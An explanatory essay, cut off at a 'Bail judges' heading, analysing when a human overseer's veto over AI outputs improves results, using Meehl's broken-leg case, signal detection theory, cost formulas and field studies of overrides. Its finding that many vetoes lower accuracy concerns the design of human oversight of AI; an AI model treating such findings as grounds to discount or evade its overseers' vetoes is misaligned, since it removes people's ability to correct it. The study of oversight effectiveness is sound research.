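# Human veto over advanced AI outputs when overseers cannot recognize genuine exceptions

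## The human veto and Meehl's broken-leg case

A human veto over an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a person's power to block its outputs before they take effect. The person who holds the veto is the overseer. Many software developers now have this role. For example, an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs commands on a computer to complete a task, pauses before deleting a folder of old database files and asks the developer for approval. Physicians have a similar power when a program proposes a diagnosis and treatment cannot begin until they sign.

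A veto rejects an output, while an override also replaces it with the person's own decision. A developer who blocks the command and leaves the files alone has only used the veto, but if the developer also moves the files to an archive, that is an override. When there are only two possible answers, such as granting or refusing parole, a veto amounts to an override. Most of the older research concerns decisions of this kind.

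Either act helps only if the output was wrong. A genuine exception is a case where the AI output is wrong for a reason the AI did not account for. Suppose a colleague needs the old files for an audit next week, and nobody has written this down anywhere the agent can read. A developer who knows about the audit has private information (facts relevant to the outcome that the overseer has and the AI lacks) and is right to refuse the command. If the command merely looks strange because it contains an option the developer has never seen, it may well be correct. The two cases can feel much alike to the overseer.

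Evaluating a veto requires comparing the AI alone, the person alone, and the AI with a human veto. Social scientists have made similar comparisons since the 1920s, using statistical formulas instead of AI. The standard example of a justified override, Meehl's broken-leg case, comes from their work.

### The broken-leg case

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* in 1954. He asked whether a trained person who weighs the facts informally predicts human behaviour better than a fixed rule that combines them mechanically. About 20 studies had compared the two by then, and the person did not clearly win in any of them.

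Meehl nevertheless took seriously the possibility that a person might notice something a formula could not. He imagined a sociologist with an equation that predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) retells the example with a Professor X, who has a 0.84 probability of going on Friday according to the equation. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is immobile in a hip cast, so it would be absurd to keep to the equation.

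This override is right because the fact is rare, nearly decisive, and recognized by the observer without doubt, and all three conditions are necessary. The equation has no term for the fact because it is rare. Ten yes-or-no facts already divide people into 1,024 groups, and no researcher can collect enough past cases to fill every group that might matter. The fact is nearly decisive because people in hip casts do not go to the cinema. Grove and Meehl stress the almost perfect reliability of the observation and the almost perfect link between the fact and the outcome. They argue that parole boards and admissions committees seldom have either. A committee member who senses that an applicant is "more mature than the file suggests" is unsure of both the fact and what follows from it.

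Such cases matter because, although each particular fact may almost never turn up, the many different facts of this kind together affect a sizable group of people. But features that only look special are also common. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a small deception by Robyn Dawes in the psychology department at the University of Oregon. The department had agreed to screen out graduate applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cut-off, but Dawes secretly passed on any who seemed to have a particular strength that the scores did not reflect. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each of them, an applicant above the cut-off had a comparable strength, so the strength, though real, was no reason to depart from the rule.

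Meehl returned to the problem in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* He answered that people will mostly use their heads because no formula exists. When a formula exists and disagrees with their judgment, he argued, they should follow their judgment if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, but otherwise very seldom.

### Whether people find the real exceptions

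That advice assumes that people left to themselves would depart from formulas too often. The broadest evidence is indirect. In 2000 William Grove, David Zald, Boyd Lebow and colleagues published *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling) of 136 studies of health and human behaviour, on subjects from medical diagnosis to parole violation and business failure. They counted a study for one side only if the gap in accuracy was about as large as the gap between hit rates of 50% and 60%. In the summary that Grove and Meehl gave ahead of publication, the formula was more accurate in 64 studies, the two were roughly equal in 64, and the person was more accurate in 8. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the final shares as 46%, 48% and just under 6%. The 8 exceptions had no field or profession in common, and neither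 experience nor training made much difference to how people did against the formula. In most of the studies, the people had all the formula's data and more.

A tie was as common as a win for the formula, so the meta-analysis does not show that human judgment is generally poor. It also does not measure a veto, because it compares the person alone with the formula alone. Grove and his colleagues left out some comparisons in which clinicians could decline to predict while the formula had to answer every case. Those clinicians were in a position rather like that of an overseer who intervenes only when sure. Luchins (2012), in *Clinical Expertise and the Limits of Explicit Knowledge*, also objects that such studies took place in the laboratory and tested single, discrete decisions, unlike real clinical work. The objection has some force for medicine, but it does not fit all the evidence. Dawes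 and colleagues cite a study of Pennsylvania's working parole system in which interviewers' ratings had almost no relation to which parolees failed within a year (the largest correlation was 0.06). A model using three facts from the file reached 0.22, which is still weak.

Grove and Meehl conclude from these comparisons that when people depart from a formula, they are generally right no more than half the time. When a prediction has two possible outcomes, a person and a formula that agree are right or wrong together, so any difference in overall accuracy comes from the cases where they disagree. Exactly one of them is right in each of those cases. If they disagree on 200 cases out of 1,000, and the person is right in 80 and the formula in 120, the person ends up with 40 fewer correct answers. A person who was right in most disagreements would be more accurate than the formula overall, but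 people are generally only as accurate or less so.

In the same article, Grove and Meehl note that many disagreements involve no supposed broken leg. The person has merely weighed the same facts less well than the formula, or less consistently from one case to the next. Suppose that 20 of the 200 disagreements were deliberate exceptions, of which the person got 15 right, and that the other 180 came from uneven weighing, of which the person got 65 right. The total is still 80. A person who accepted the formula everywhere except in those 20 cases would get 10 more answers right than the formula alone, while one who gave up only the deliberate exceptions would do even worse than before. Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two groups. The distinction matters because an overseer can use a veto either to catch exceptions or to reject whatever differs from the answer they would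 have given.

More direct evidence comes from experiments in which people see the formula's answer and may change it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in a 1989 article in *Science* that clinicians who can override a formula find too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones. In their 1993 chapter, Dawes and colleagues report that people who tried to improve on a model did worse than the model alone in the few settings where anyone had tested it. In one experiment, participants had to pick the winner of a baseball Most Valuable Player award from past candidates. The experimenters told them, correctly, that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have produced 14 correct answers, but the average participant got fewer. Those who knew baseball well did worse than those who did not, apparently because they used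 the rule less often. Their knowledge of the game seems to have given them reasons to make exceptions.

An award from decades ago is limited evidence for a general law, and the chapter acknowledges that the number of settings is small. But the baseball result agrees with an earlier one from psychiatry, in which experts given a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis were still less accurate than the rule. Records of real overrides provide a wider test.

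### Why the same facts are not enough

Recht offers a mathematical reason for this pattern. Sort all cases into groups with identical recorded data. A forecaster who works only from those data has to give everyone in a group the same forecast, a probability p. Let q be the share of the group for whom the event happens. If the penalty for each forecast is the squared distance between p and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the average penalty in the group is

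q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p².

This is smallest when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's own rate, and no insight into the same data can improve on it on average. The best p may be different under other scoring rules, but it still depends only on q and the rule. Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that once people agree to score predictions by averages, the score determines which procedure is best.

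The argument still allows an observer to beat a formula in two ways. The formula uses only an estimate of q from past cases, which can be poor or out of date. The observer may also know a fact that divides the group. The broken leg moves Professor X from a group in which 84% go to the cinema to a tiny one in which almost nobody does. An overseer's veto can therefore raise average accuracy if the overseer has information the system lacks, or if the system makes poor use of the information it has. Confidence alone, or long experience with the same data, is not enough.

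### What changes with a capable AI

Meehl confined his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers and data that a machine could process. Capable AI systems are no longer bound by either limit, and this changes the broken-leg case in ways that do not all favour the overseer.

The sociologist could read the equation and see that it had no term for injuries. An overseer can rarely tell what a modern system has left out. Recht observes that language models can now process detailed electronic health records, so a physician who spots a drug allergy in a patient's notes cannot assume that the program overlooked it. If the program has already taken the allergy into account, as it may have, a veto on that ground counts the fact twice. The information available only to the person also changes over time. Dawes and colleagues mention a 1989 study in which a critical-care physician who had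 examined the patients predicted outcomes better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. By 1991 its successor, APACHE-III, was more accurate than such judgments in predicting who would survive to leave hospital. Some facts do remain unavailable to the system, like the audit that nobody wrote down.

AI outputs have also become open-ended. When the only possible answers are yes and no, correctly rejecting one identifies the other. But rejecting a flawed computer program does not produce a working one, and the overseer's replacement may be worse than the original. Grove and Meehl's arithmetic fails here because both sides of a disagreement can be wrong. Meehl thought human expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, but he wrote when no machine could attempt them, so his view is weak support for trusting human judgment over systems that can.

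The largest change with advanced AI is that the system may know more than its overseer. Grove and Meehl found no study in which the formula had more data than the person. An AI agent, however, may have read a company's entire code base while the developer supervising it has read a tenth, and the developer may also be the weaker reasoner. The classic studies did not test that arrangement, though they give grounds for pessimism because people with equal or better information seldom beat even simple formulas. But recognizing an exception is a different skill from general ability, since a person could notice the professor's cast without any training in sociology.

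### Standards of success and the overseer's error rates

People may judge a human veto by either of two standards. The stricter one requires the AI with a veto to beat the AI alone, while the more lenient one requires it to do no worse than the person alone. In a bankruptcy prediction study that Dawes and colleagues describe, loan officers correctly classified 74% of firms and a statistical method 82%. If the officers had been able to override the method and had finished at 78%, a bank that used to rely on its officers would have gained four percentage points. But the overrides would have lowered accuracy by four points compared with leaving the method alone. The lenient standard is suited to deciding whether to give people an AI, but the strict one is needed to judge whether the veto itself improves accuracy.

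Which side of that line a veto falls on depends on three rates. The error rate is the share of AI outputs that are wrong. The catch rate is the share of wrong outputs that the overseer vetoes, and the false-veto rate is the share of good outputs that the overseer vetoes. If an agent proposes 1,000 commands, 50 of them wrong, and the developer blocks 30 of the wrong ones and 95 of the 950 good ones, the error rate is 5%, the catch rate is 60% and the false-veto rate is 10%.

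An overseer's catch rate means little without the rate at which they block good outputs, and the reverse is also true. An overseer who blocks everything catches every error, and one who approves everything never blocks a good output. Neither has any discrimination, which is how well an overseer separates wrong outputs from good ones, regardless of how readily they veto. A low catch rate can come from poor discrimination, rubber-stamping (approving outputs without examining them enough to find an error), or automation bias (the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it).

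Meehl's 1957 advice changes how readily an overseer vetoes, but it doesn't make the overseer better at telling a genuine exception from an odd-looking case. An overseer who vetoes only when the case is as clear as a broken leg will reject fewer good outputs, but will also let through some errors that a more suspicious person would have stopped. Whether this is better overall depends on the error rate and on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

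## How to calculate whether a veto helps

Veto power changes the outcome only when the overseer blocks an output. Its net effect, compared with letting the AI act alone, is therefore the damage prevented by blocking wrong outputs minus the benefit lost by blocking good ones.

### The gain per output

Write e for the error rate, h for the catch rate and f for the false-veto rate. Let B be the average amount that a correct veto saves and C the average amount that a false veto costs, both in the same unit, such as dollars or hours of work. A share e of the outputs are wrong, the overseer blocks a share h of those, and each block saves B. A share 1 − e are good, the overseer blocks a share f of those, and each block costs C. The average gain per output is

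V = e·h·B − (1 − e)·f·C.

The developer who reviewed 1,000 commands blocked 30 wrong ones and 95 good ones. If a wrong command takes four hours to repair and a false veto wastes one hour, the vetoes save 120 hours and waste 95, a net gain of 25 hours. If a wrong command takes only one hour to repair, the same vetoes waste 65 more hours than they save.

McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, derive a more general version. They split the expected result of a person's decisions into the result of carrying out the algorithm's recommendations directly and the gain or loss from the person's departures, which is V. A veto therefore meets the strict standard of beating the AI alone when V is positive. A loss is a practical concern because, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, overseers can introduce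 errors of their own. They judge human oversight by how far it reduces harm.

V is positive when e·h·B is larger than (1 − e)·f·C. Dividing both sides by e·f·B gives the condition

h/f > ((1 − e)/e)·(C/B).

The left side is the overseer's chance of blocking a wrong output divided by the chance of blocking a good one. The right side is the number of good outputs for every wrong one, multiplied by the harm of blocking a good output relative to the harm of allowing a wrong one. With 19 good commands for every wrong one and equal harms, the developer would have to be more than 19 times as likely to block a wrong command as a good one for the veto to help, but was actually 6 times as likely.

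The condition can also be written in terms of the vetoes alone. Vetoes help on average if more than C/(B + C) of them are correct. When B equals C, this threshold is one half, which is Grove and Meehl's point about disagreements between a person and a formula. McLaughlin and Spiess reach a rule of the same form for a manager deciding whether to hire. The manager should hire when the probability that the applicant is good exceeds the loss from a bad hire divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from turning away a good worker.

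### An overseer who cannot tell exceptions from noise

Suppose that an overseer vetoes whatever looks odd, and that good outputs look odd just as often as wrong ones. The overseer then blocks the same share of both groups, so h = f. Call this share v. The formula becomes

V = v·[e·B − (1 − e)·C].

The expression in brackets is the gain per output from rejecting everything, since h and f both equal 1 in that case. An overseer with no discrimination therefore gets a fraction v of that gain.

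People normally let an AI act by default because accepting all its outputs is better than rejecting them all. Wherever that is true, the bracket is negative, and so is V for any overseer with h = f who vetoes at all. Such an overseer does best by never using the veto. If the bracket is positive, rejecting everything is better than having this overseer veto only some outputs, and approval should not be the default.

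For example, suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and blocking a good output does as much harm as releasing a wrong one. An overseer who blocks a random tenth of 1,000 outputs stops, on average, 5 wrong ones and 95 good ones, for a net loss of 90. The overseer could still cite the 5 blocked errors as proof that the veto works.

A catch rate slightly above the false-veto rate may still not be enough, as another way of writing the formula makes clear:

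V = f·[e·B − (1 − e)·C] + (h − f)·e·B.

The first term is the loss from vetoing at random at rate f, and the remaining term is how much discrimination reduces that loss. For the developer with h = 60% and f = 10%, random vetoes would lose 90 per 1,000 outputs. Discrimination reduces that loss by 25, to 65.

### How the error rate changes the result

The same overseer can be useful with one AI system and harmful with another. In the table, only the AI's error rate varies. The catch rate stays at 60%, the false-veto rate stays at 10%, and B equals C. The net change is the number of correct vetoes minus the number of false ones.

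| Error rate | Wrong outputs vetoed, per 1,000 | Good outputs vetoed, per 1,000 | Net change, per 1,000 | Share of vetoes that are correct | h/f needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 120 | 80 | +40 | 60% | 4 |
| 5% | 30 | 95 | −65 | 24% | 19 |
| 1% | 6 | 99 | −93 | about 6% | 99 |

With a ratio of 6, this overseer's veto helps when more than one output in seven is wrong. Below that error rate the veto does harm, even though the overseer is no worse at telling wrong outputs from good ones, because there are fewer errors to catch and more good outputs to block by mistake.

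*Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (Meehl and Rosen, 1955) applied this argument to psychological tests. It argued that a test is efficient only if it allows more correct decisions than the base rate alone. The base rate is how common a condition is among the people tested. If 95% of a group are healthy, a clinician who calls everyone healthy is right 95% of the time, and using a test that finds many of the sick can still make the clinician right less often. Similarly, at a 5% error rate, an overseer who approves everything gets 950 outputs in 1,000 right, while the overseer in the table gets 885 right.

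*Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments* recounts that Meehl and Rosen also noticed their colleagues tended to confuse how often people with a condition show a sign with how often people who show the sign have the condition. This mistake makes such tests seem better than they are. The overseer in the last row of the table catches 60% of errors, but only about 6% of the vetoes are right. Someone who learns only the first figure may well conclude that most of the vetoes are right.

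The assumption of equal costs is the part of the example least favourable to the veto. A command that erases the only copy of a customer database does far more damage than an hour's delay. If B is 100 times C and the error rate stays at 1%, the 6 correct vetoes save 600C and the 99 false ones lose 99C, for a net gain of 501C per 1,000 outputs. About 6% of vetoes are still correct, but only about 1% need to be correct for the veto to help.

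At that extreme, however, approving the AI's outputs by default is hardly justified. Rejecting all 1,000 outputs would gain 1,000 units and lose 990, so even an overseer with no discrimination would do no net harm. The overseer in the table is useful at much lower stakes. With h/f = 6 and a 1% error rate, the veto helps once B is more than 16.5 times C. Between 16.5 and 99 times, accepting everything is better than rejecting everything, and all of the gain comes from the overseer's discrimination.

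### Discrimination and the veto threshold

The table treats 60% and 10% as fixed, but an overseer can change them by vetoing less readily. Signal detection theory, which researchers use to study judgments from noisy evidence, such as whether a faint sound was present, describes this effect. It separates how well a person can tell two situations apart from how much evidence they want before reacting.

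Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied signal detection theory to people who oversee AI. They argue that effective oversight depends on detecting errors reliably, which in turn depends on sensitivity (called discrimination here) and response bias, the tendency to report an error given some perceived evidence of one. Features of the task, the AI system and the person can affect both. They also count unfair outputs as errors, but nobody can compute a catch rate for unfairness until someone has chosen a standard of fairness. A hospital, by contrast, can compare a diagnosis with what later happened to the patient.

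*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) applies the simplest version of the theory to people working with automated classifiers. In this version, every case gives the observer an impression of a certain strength. For an overseer, this is how suspicious an output seems. Impressions of good outputs follow a bell curve, and impressions of wrong outputs follow a second bell curve of the same width, shifted towards greater suspicion. The overseer vetoes every output that seems more suspicious than some threshold.

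The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is the measure of discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime". If z(x) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share x of the curve below it, then

d′ = z(h) − z(f).

For a catch rate (h) of 60% and a false-veto rate (f) of 10%, d′ is 0.25 + 1.28, or about 1.5. When d′ is zero, the two curves coincide, so h equals f at every threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both h and f without changing d′.

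Accuracy alone cannot show whether an overseer's discrimination or threshold has changed. Suppose 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. An overseer who catches 60% of the errors and blocks 10% of the good outputs makes 840 correct decisions, and so does one who catches 30% and blocks 2.5%. Their discrimination is nearly the same (1.5 and 1.4), but their thresholds are very different. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a false veto, the more suspicious overseer prevents almost twice as much net harm. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that studies of AI assistance can miss such differences if they report only accuracy and agreement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), whose overseers are language models, adds that the distinction matters for design because a judge may improve by getting better at telling sound work from flawed work or merely by becoming more suspicious.

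A d′ of 1.5 is not a pessimistic assumption. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applied Langer and colleagues' account to 10 datasets with over 41,000 human judgments on questions with two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. The AI was right in 77% of cases. People's own answers conflicted with the AI's when it was right in 21% of all cases, and when it was wrong in 13%. In these disagreements, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong.

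These averages allow a rough estimate of h and f. In 1,000 cases, people rejected about 104 wrong answers and 139 correct ones, so the catch rate (h) was about 45% and the false-veto rate (f) about 18%. The ratio of h to f is 2.5, but it would have to exceed 3.3 for vetoes to help at this error rate. Vetoes therefore left about 35 fewer correct answers per 1,000 than the AI alone would give. The estimate of d′ is only 0.8. It assumes that people never rejected an AI answer they already agreed with, and it averages over very different tasks. For some of the datasets, Berger and colleagues had to infer the rejections by comparing separate groups of people with and without AI advice.

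How to fix poor results depends on whether people use the wrong threshold for overriding the AI or discriminate poorly between its correct and incorrect outputs. In a task about fake hotel reviews, the AI was 87% accurate and unaided people were 51% accurate. Berger and colleagues calculate that following the AI more often would have been enough for people to match an alternative procedure in which a second person settles each disagreement. For book reviews, where people were 88% accurate and the AI 84%, people would have had to discriminate much better to match that procedure.

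### The best threshold, and why it may mean almost no vetoes

An overseer who wants the largest gain should veto an output when the expected saving exceeds the expected cost. This happens when the impression it gives is sufficiently more common among wrong outputs than among good ones. The ratio of those two frequencies must exceed

((1 − e)/e)·(C/B).

In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) give an equivalent rule for people who check AI-assisted work. They use it to define two ways of getting the threshold wrong, over-reliance (demanding too much evidence for the stakes) and reflexive suspicion (demanding too little). They observe that a test that scores only the errors people catch rewards suspicion.

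This is the same expression that h/f must exceed for a veto to help at all, but here it applies to the least suspicious output that the overseer still vetoes. A veto can therefore help overall even when the overseer vetoes too readily. The next table gives the best thresholds for an overseer with the same d′ of about 1.5, with the last two columns in units of C.

| Error rate | B relative to C | Best catch rate | Best false-veto rate | Net gain per 1,000, best threshold | Net gain per 1,000, h = 60% and f = 10% |
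|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | equal | 45% | 4.7% | +51 | +40 |
| 5% | equal | 12.5% | 0.4% | +3 | −65 |
| 1% | equal | 1.3% | 0.01% | +0.05 | −93 |
| 1% | 100 times | 78% | 22% | +559 | +501 |

If 1% of outputs are wrong, and vetoing a good output is as bad as missing an error, this overseer should veto an output only if it seems almost 3.8 standard deviations more suspicious than a typical good one. A typical wrong output seems only 1.5 standard deviations more suspicious, so very few errors reach the threshold. Out of 100,000 outputs, the overseer would veto about 21 (13 wrong and 8 good) and let 987 errors through.

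A near-zero veto rate does not prove that an overseer is rubber-stamping, since it can also be the best an attentive overseer can do. In this case the veto is worth almost nothing, with a net gain of about 5 in 100,000 outputs, and an overseer who approved everything unread would do nearly as well. When B is 100 times C, the best threshold has the overseer blocking about 23% of all outputs, so an almost empty record of vetoes would be a reason for concern. A veto rate is therefore hard to interpret without estimates of the error rate and the stakes.

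Better discrimination would help, but it can take a lot of resources. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) models checking as the accumulation of evidence from human skill, repeated inspection and automated tools. In that model, d′ grows with the square root of the total evidence, so doubling d′ takes four times as much evidence. At a 1% error rate, doubling this overseer's d′ to about 3 would raise the best catch rate to about 50%, and the overseer would wrongly block about one good output in 800. If blocking a good output is as harmful as missing a bad one, the net gain would still be only about 4 per 1,000 outputs.

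However, the two bell curves describe broken-leg cases poorly, because in that model evidence comes in all strengths and overwhelming evidence is extremely rare. Suppose instead that an overseer has decisive private information about a tenth of the errors, like the developer who knew about the audit, and blocks one good output in 10,000. At a 1% error rate, this overseer stops 100 wrong outputs and about 10 good ones in every 100,000. If blocking a good output does as much harm as missing a wrong one, the net gain is 90, about 20 times the most that an overseer with a moderately good sense of what looks wrong (a d′ of 1.5) could gain under the bell-curve model.

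### What the formula leaves out

B and C depend on what replaces the rejected output. For a yes-or-no decision where an error in either direction does damage L, both equal L. For open-ended work, suppose a developer who blocks a command always writes another, and 30% of the replacements are wrong. A correct veto then saves only 0.7L on average, and a false one costs 0.3L. At a 5% error rate, with the usual 60% of wrong commands and 10% of correct ones vetoed, the veto loses 7.5L per 1,000 commands, compared with 65L when B and C both equal L. If the agent instead finds another correct way to do the task, and the only cost is a delay worth 0.05L, the same veto gains about 24L.

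People and the AI may also make errors on the same cases. In Berger and colleagues' averages, people's own answers were wrong in about 27% of the cases the AI got right, but in about 43% of the cases it got wrong. People who reject only answers they disagree with cannot catch errors they would have made themselves. A catch rate measured on the AI's actual mistakes already accounts for this, but one estimated from people's general accuracy will be too high. Shared errors also make replacements worse. If the developer's own command is wrong 60% of the time when the AI's was wrong, a correct veto saves only 0.4L on average.

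Agreement between a person and an AI is weaker confirmation when both rely on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses people who do not account for this. In its model, once the overlap in their information passes one half, a person makes worse decisions with help from a weak AI than with no AI, because the AI adds little new information and the person misuses what it does provide.

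Averages can hide large differences between errors. If nine of ten wrong commands each take an hour to repair and the tenth destroys 100 hours of work, an overseer who catches six of the small errors has a catch rate of 60% but saves only 6 of the 109 hours. Multiplying the six vetoes by the average damage would give 65 hours saved. When harm varies this much, h should be the share of total harm the overseer prevents, not the share of errors caught.

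V also covers only the direct results of individual outputs. For instance, it omits the argument from the off-switch game, a model in which an AI that is unsure what people want has a reason to let them stop it.

Finally, the formula treats the overseer's time as free. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) includes it in a rule for checking what a program has read from financial documents. Let k be the cost of one review, L the loss from an error, and r the share of outputs that are still wrong after review. In the notation used here, review is better than immediate acceptance only if

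e > r + k/L.

At a 1% error rate, even a perfect reviewer (r = 0) is worth paying only if an error costs more than 100 times as much as a review. For yes-or-no decisions, an overseer who catches the usual 60% of errors and rejects the usual 10% of good answers would leave 0.4% of outputs wrong and make another 9.9% wrong. That raises the error rate from 1% to r = 10.3%, so the review does harm even if it costs nothing. In this rule, e is the error rate among the outputs the overseer reviews, so it rises if the overseer sees mainly the outputs most likely to be wrong.

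## What records of real overrides show

Whether a veto helps depends on the overseer's catch rate and false-veto rate, which can only be learned by observation. Many organisations let staff overrule a predictive tool and keep records of what the tool recommended, what the person did and what happened afterwards. Researchers have studied such records from hospitals, supply-chain companies, a bail court and a child-welfare hotline. The results differ widely, even between people who do the same job with the same tool.

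### A test for private information

A person can be less accurate than an AI and still have information the AI lacks. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) describe an outcome that depends on two facts. The algorithm has only the first fact but weighs it precisely, while the expert has both and weighs them crudely. The algorithm may well predict better, but comparing their accuracy would not reveal that the expert's predictions contain information that no algorithm limited to the first fact could supply.

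Their test therefore compares cases with the same X, the data the algorithm uses. A person with no private information may still make different decisions, D, in two such cases, but the differences will be unrelated to the outcomes, Y. In symbols, Y ⊥ D | X, which means that once X is known, D carries no further information about Y.

To check this, an analyst sorts the cases into pairs with the same X, tosses a coin for each pair, and swaps the two decisions if it lands heads. Repeating this 1,000 times produces 1,000 shuffled records. If the real record contains fewer mistakes than almost all the shuffled ones, chance is a poor explanation, and the person probably used information not in X.

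Alur and colleagues applied the test to physicians' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. A standard measure, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the risk from nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse. They counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment for the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or returned to hospital in that time. Physicians admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had a bad outcome. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have caught 98% of the bad outcomes, compared with the physicians' 99%, and would have been right in 60% of cases, compared with their 55%.

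The physicians nevertheless passed the test. The analysts formed 1,000 pairs of patients who matched on all nine facts. In 44 pairs, the physicians had admitted one patient and sent the other home, and exactly one of the two had a bad outcome. They had admitted the patient who had the bad outcome in 42 of those 44 pairs, where chance would give about 22. The score does not include, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely, but a physician can ask about them.

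Passing the test shows that private information exists, but not that overrides improve outcomes. It is evidence that h is higher than f among cases the algorithm cannot tell apart, but a veto helps only if h/f exceeds the break-even ratio. The test also needs closely matched cases, which become scarce when an algorithm has many inputs. An analyst can instead pair cases that the AI scored the same, but then a person may pass just by using the AI's data better than the AI did.

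Another difficulty arises when the person's decision changes the outcome. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) adapted the test to advisers at Georgia State University, who used a system that flagged students at risk. The advisers recorded 20 kinds of action, such as recommending a schedule of courses. Among students with similar records at enrolment, five of these predicted either high grades that term or whether the student returned the next term. Those five made up 67% of all actions in the analysis.

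For three of the five, students who received the help did worse. The advice may have harmed them, or the advisers may have noticed trouble that the system had missed and only partly made up for it. Schechtman and colleagues prove that data on X, the action and the outcome are not enough to establish that an action was well chosen. The advisers' notes do mention money problems and personal circumstances that are missing from administrative data. One adviser found a schedule with classrooms close together for a student who could not walk far for medical reasons. But because the analysts matched students on facts from enrolment, an adviser who only reacted to last term's grades, which a warning system can also use, could have passed too.

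### The outcome of the rejected option

Counting correct vetoes requires knowing what would have happened without them, and often nobody finds out. When a developer blocks a command, it never runs, and when a judge detains a defendant, the defendant cannot miss a court date.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and a judge detains 20 of them. Of the 80 who go free, 8 commit misconduct before trial. If the judge chose well, 10 of the 20 detained defendants might have done the same, so half of the overrides were correct. If the judge chose at random, only about 2 would have, so about 18 of the overrides were mistakes. The court's records look the same in both cases because they don't show what the detained defendants would have done if released.

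We can't observe whether detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released, and this gap is large enough to make a simple comparison of judges with an algorithm useless. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared a group of bail judges with an algorithm under two extreme assumptions, first that no detained defendant would have committed misconduct and then that all would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

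Hiring has the same gap, since an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have performed. One way around it is to compare decision-makers. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied managers who could override the results of a hiring test. Angelova and colleagues report that the managers with high override rates made worse hires overall. This comparison is fair only if the managers choose from similar applicants. It also covers only how often managers override the test, so a manager who makes very few exceptions might still make good ones.

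### Demand planners and merchants

Forecasting largely avoids the problem. Demand planners estimate how much of each product a company will sell, usually by adjusting a computer's forecast. The company learns its actual sales whichever forecast it used, so an analyst can compare both the computer's forecast and the planner's with the result, unless the product ran out of stock.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) draws on more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. Planners' larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while smaller ones often made the forecast worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and more often went in the wrong direction, which suggests planners were too optimistic about sales.

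A plausible reason for the difference in size is that planners need a definite reason, such as the loss of a big customer, to change a forecast by half, but will change it by a few per cent just because the number looks wrong. Planners made many more changes than rare exceptions could justify. According to *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, an article on the same research, staff at a food manufacturer adjusted 91% of the computer's forecasts. Four forecasters at a retailer adjusted only about 8% of their more than 26,000 weekly forecasts, but this was still some 2,000 changes a week.

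Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically improved the forecasts for only just over half of the products. Downward adjustments, particularly large ones, again did better than upward ones. They found only weak evidence that planners made effective use of information the algorithm lacked, and planners seemed to respond to cues of little or no value. However, correcting the adjusted forecasts for the planners' usual bias made them more accurate, so a company may be able to repair some poor overrides without removing the power to make them.

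Companies want profit, and accuracy is only a proxy for it. Two field experiments on vehicle parts measured profit directly by comparing results with and without the power to override. The first, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020), found that letting merchants overrule a data-driven tool reduced profitability by 5.77%. Their overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining ones. A newer product has a short sales history, so a tool has less data to learn from and a merchant's knowledge of the market is more likely to help.

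The second experiment had the opposite result. Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele (2025), in *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, let merchants change the sales forecast that went into an inventory algorithm, and profitability was 4.92% higher than under full automation. The gain probably did not come from new products alone, because Kesavan and colleagues count only 521 growing products among the 17,476 in the experiment. The two results may differ partly because these merchants corrected an input and left the remaining calculation to the algorithm. A merchant who expects higher demand for a brake pad can raise the forecast without working out how many each shop should stock. This explanation is tentative, because the experiments may have differed in other ways. Kesavan and colleagues also found that better forecasts do not always raise profits, which is a reason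 to be careful with studies that measure only accuracy.

### Bail judges

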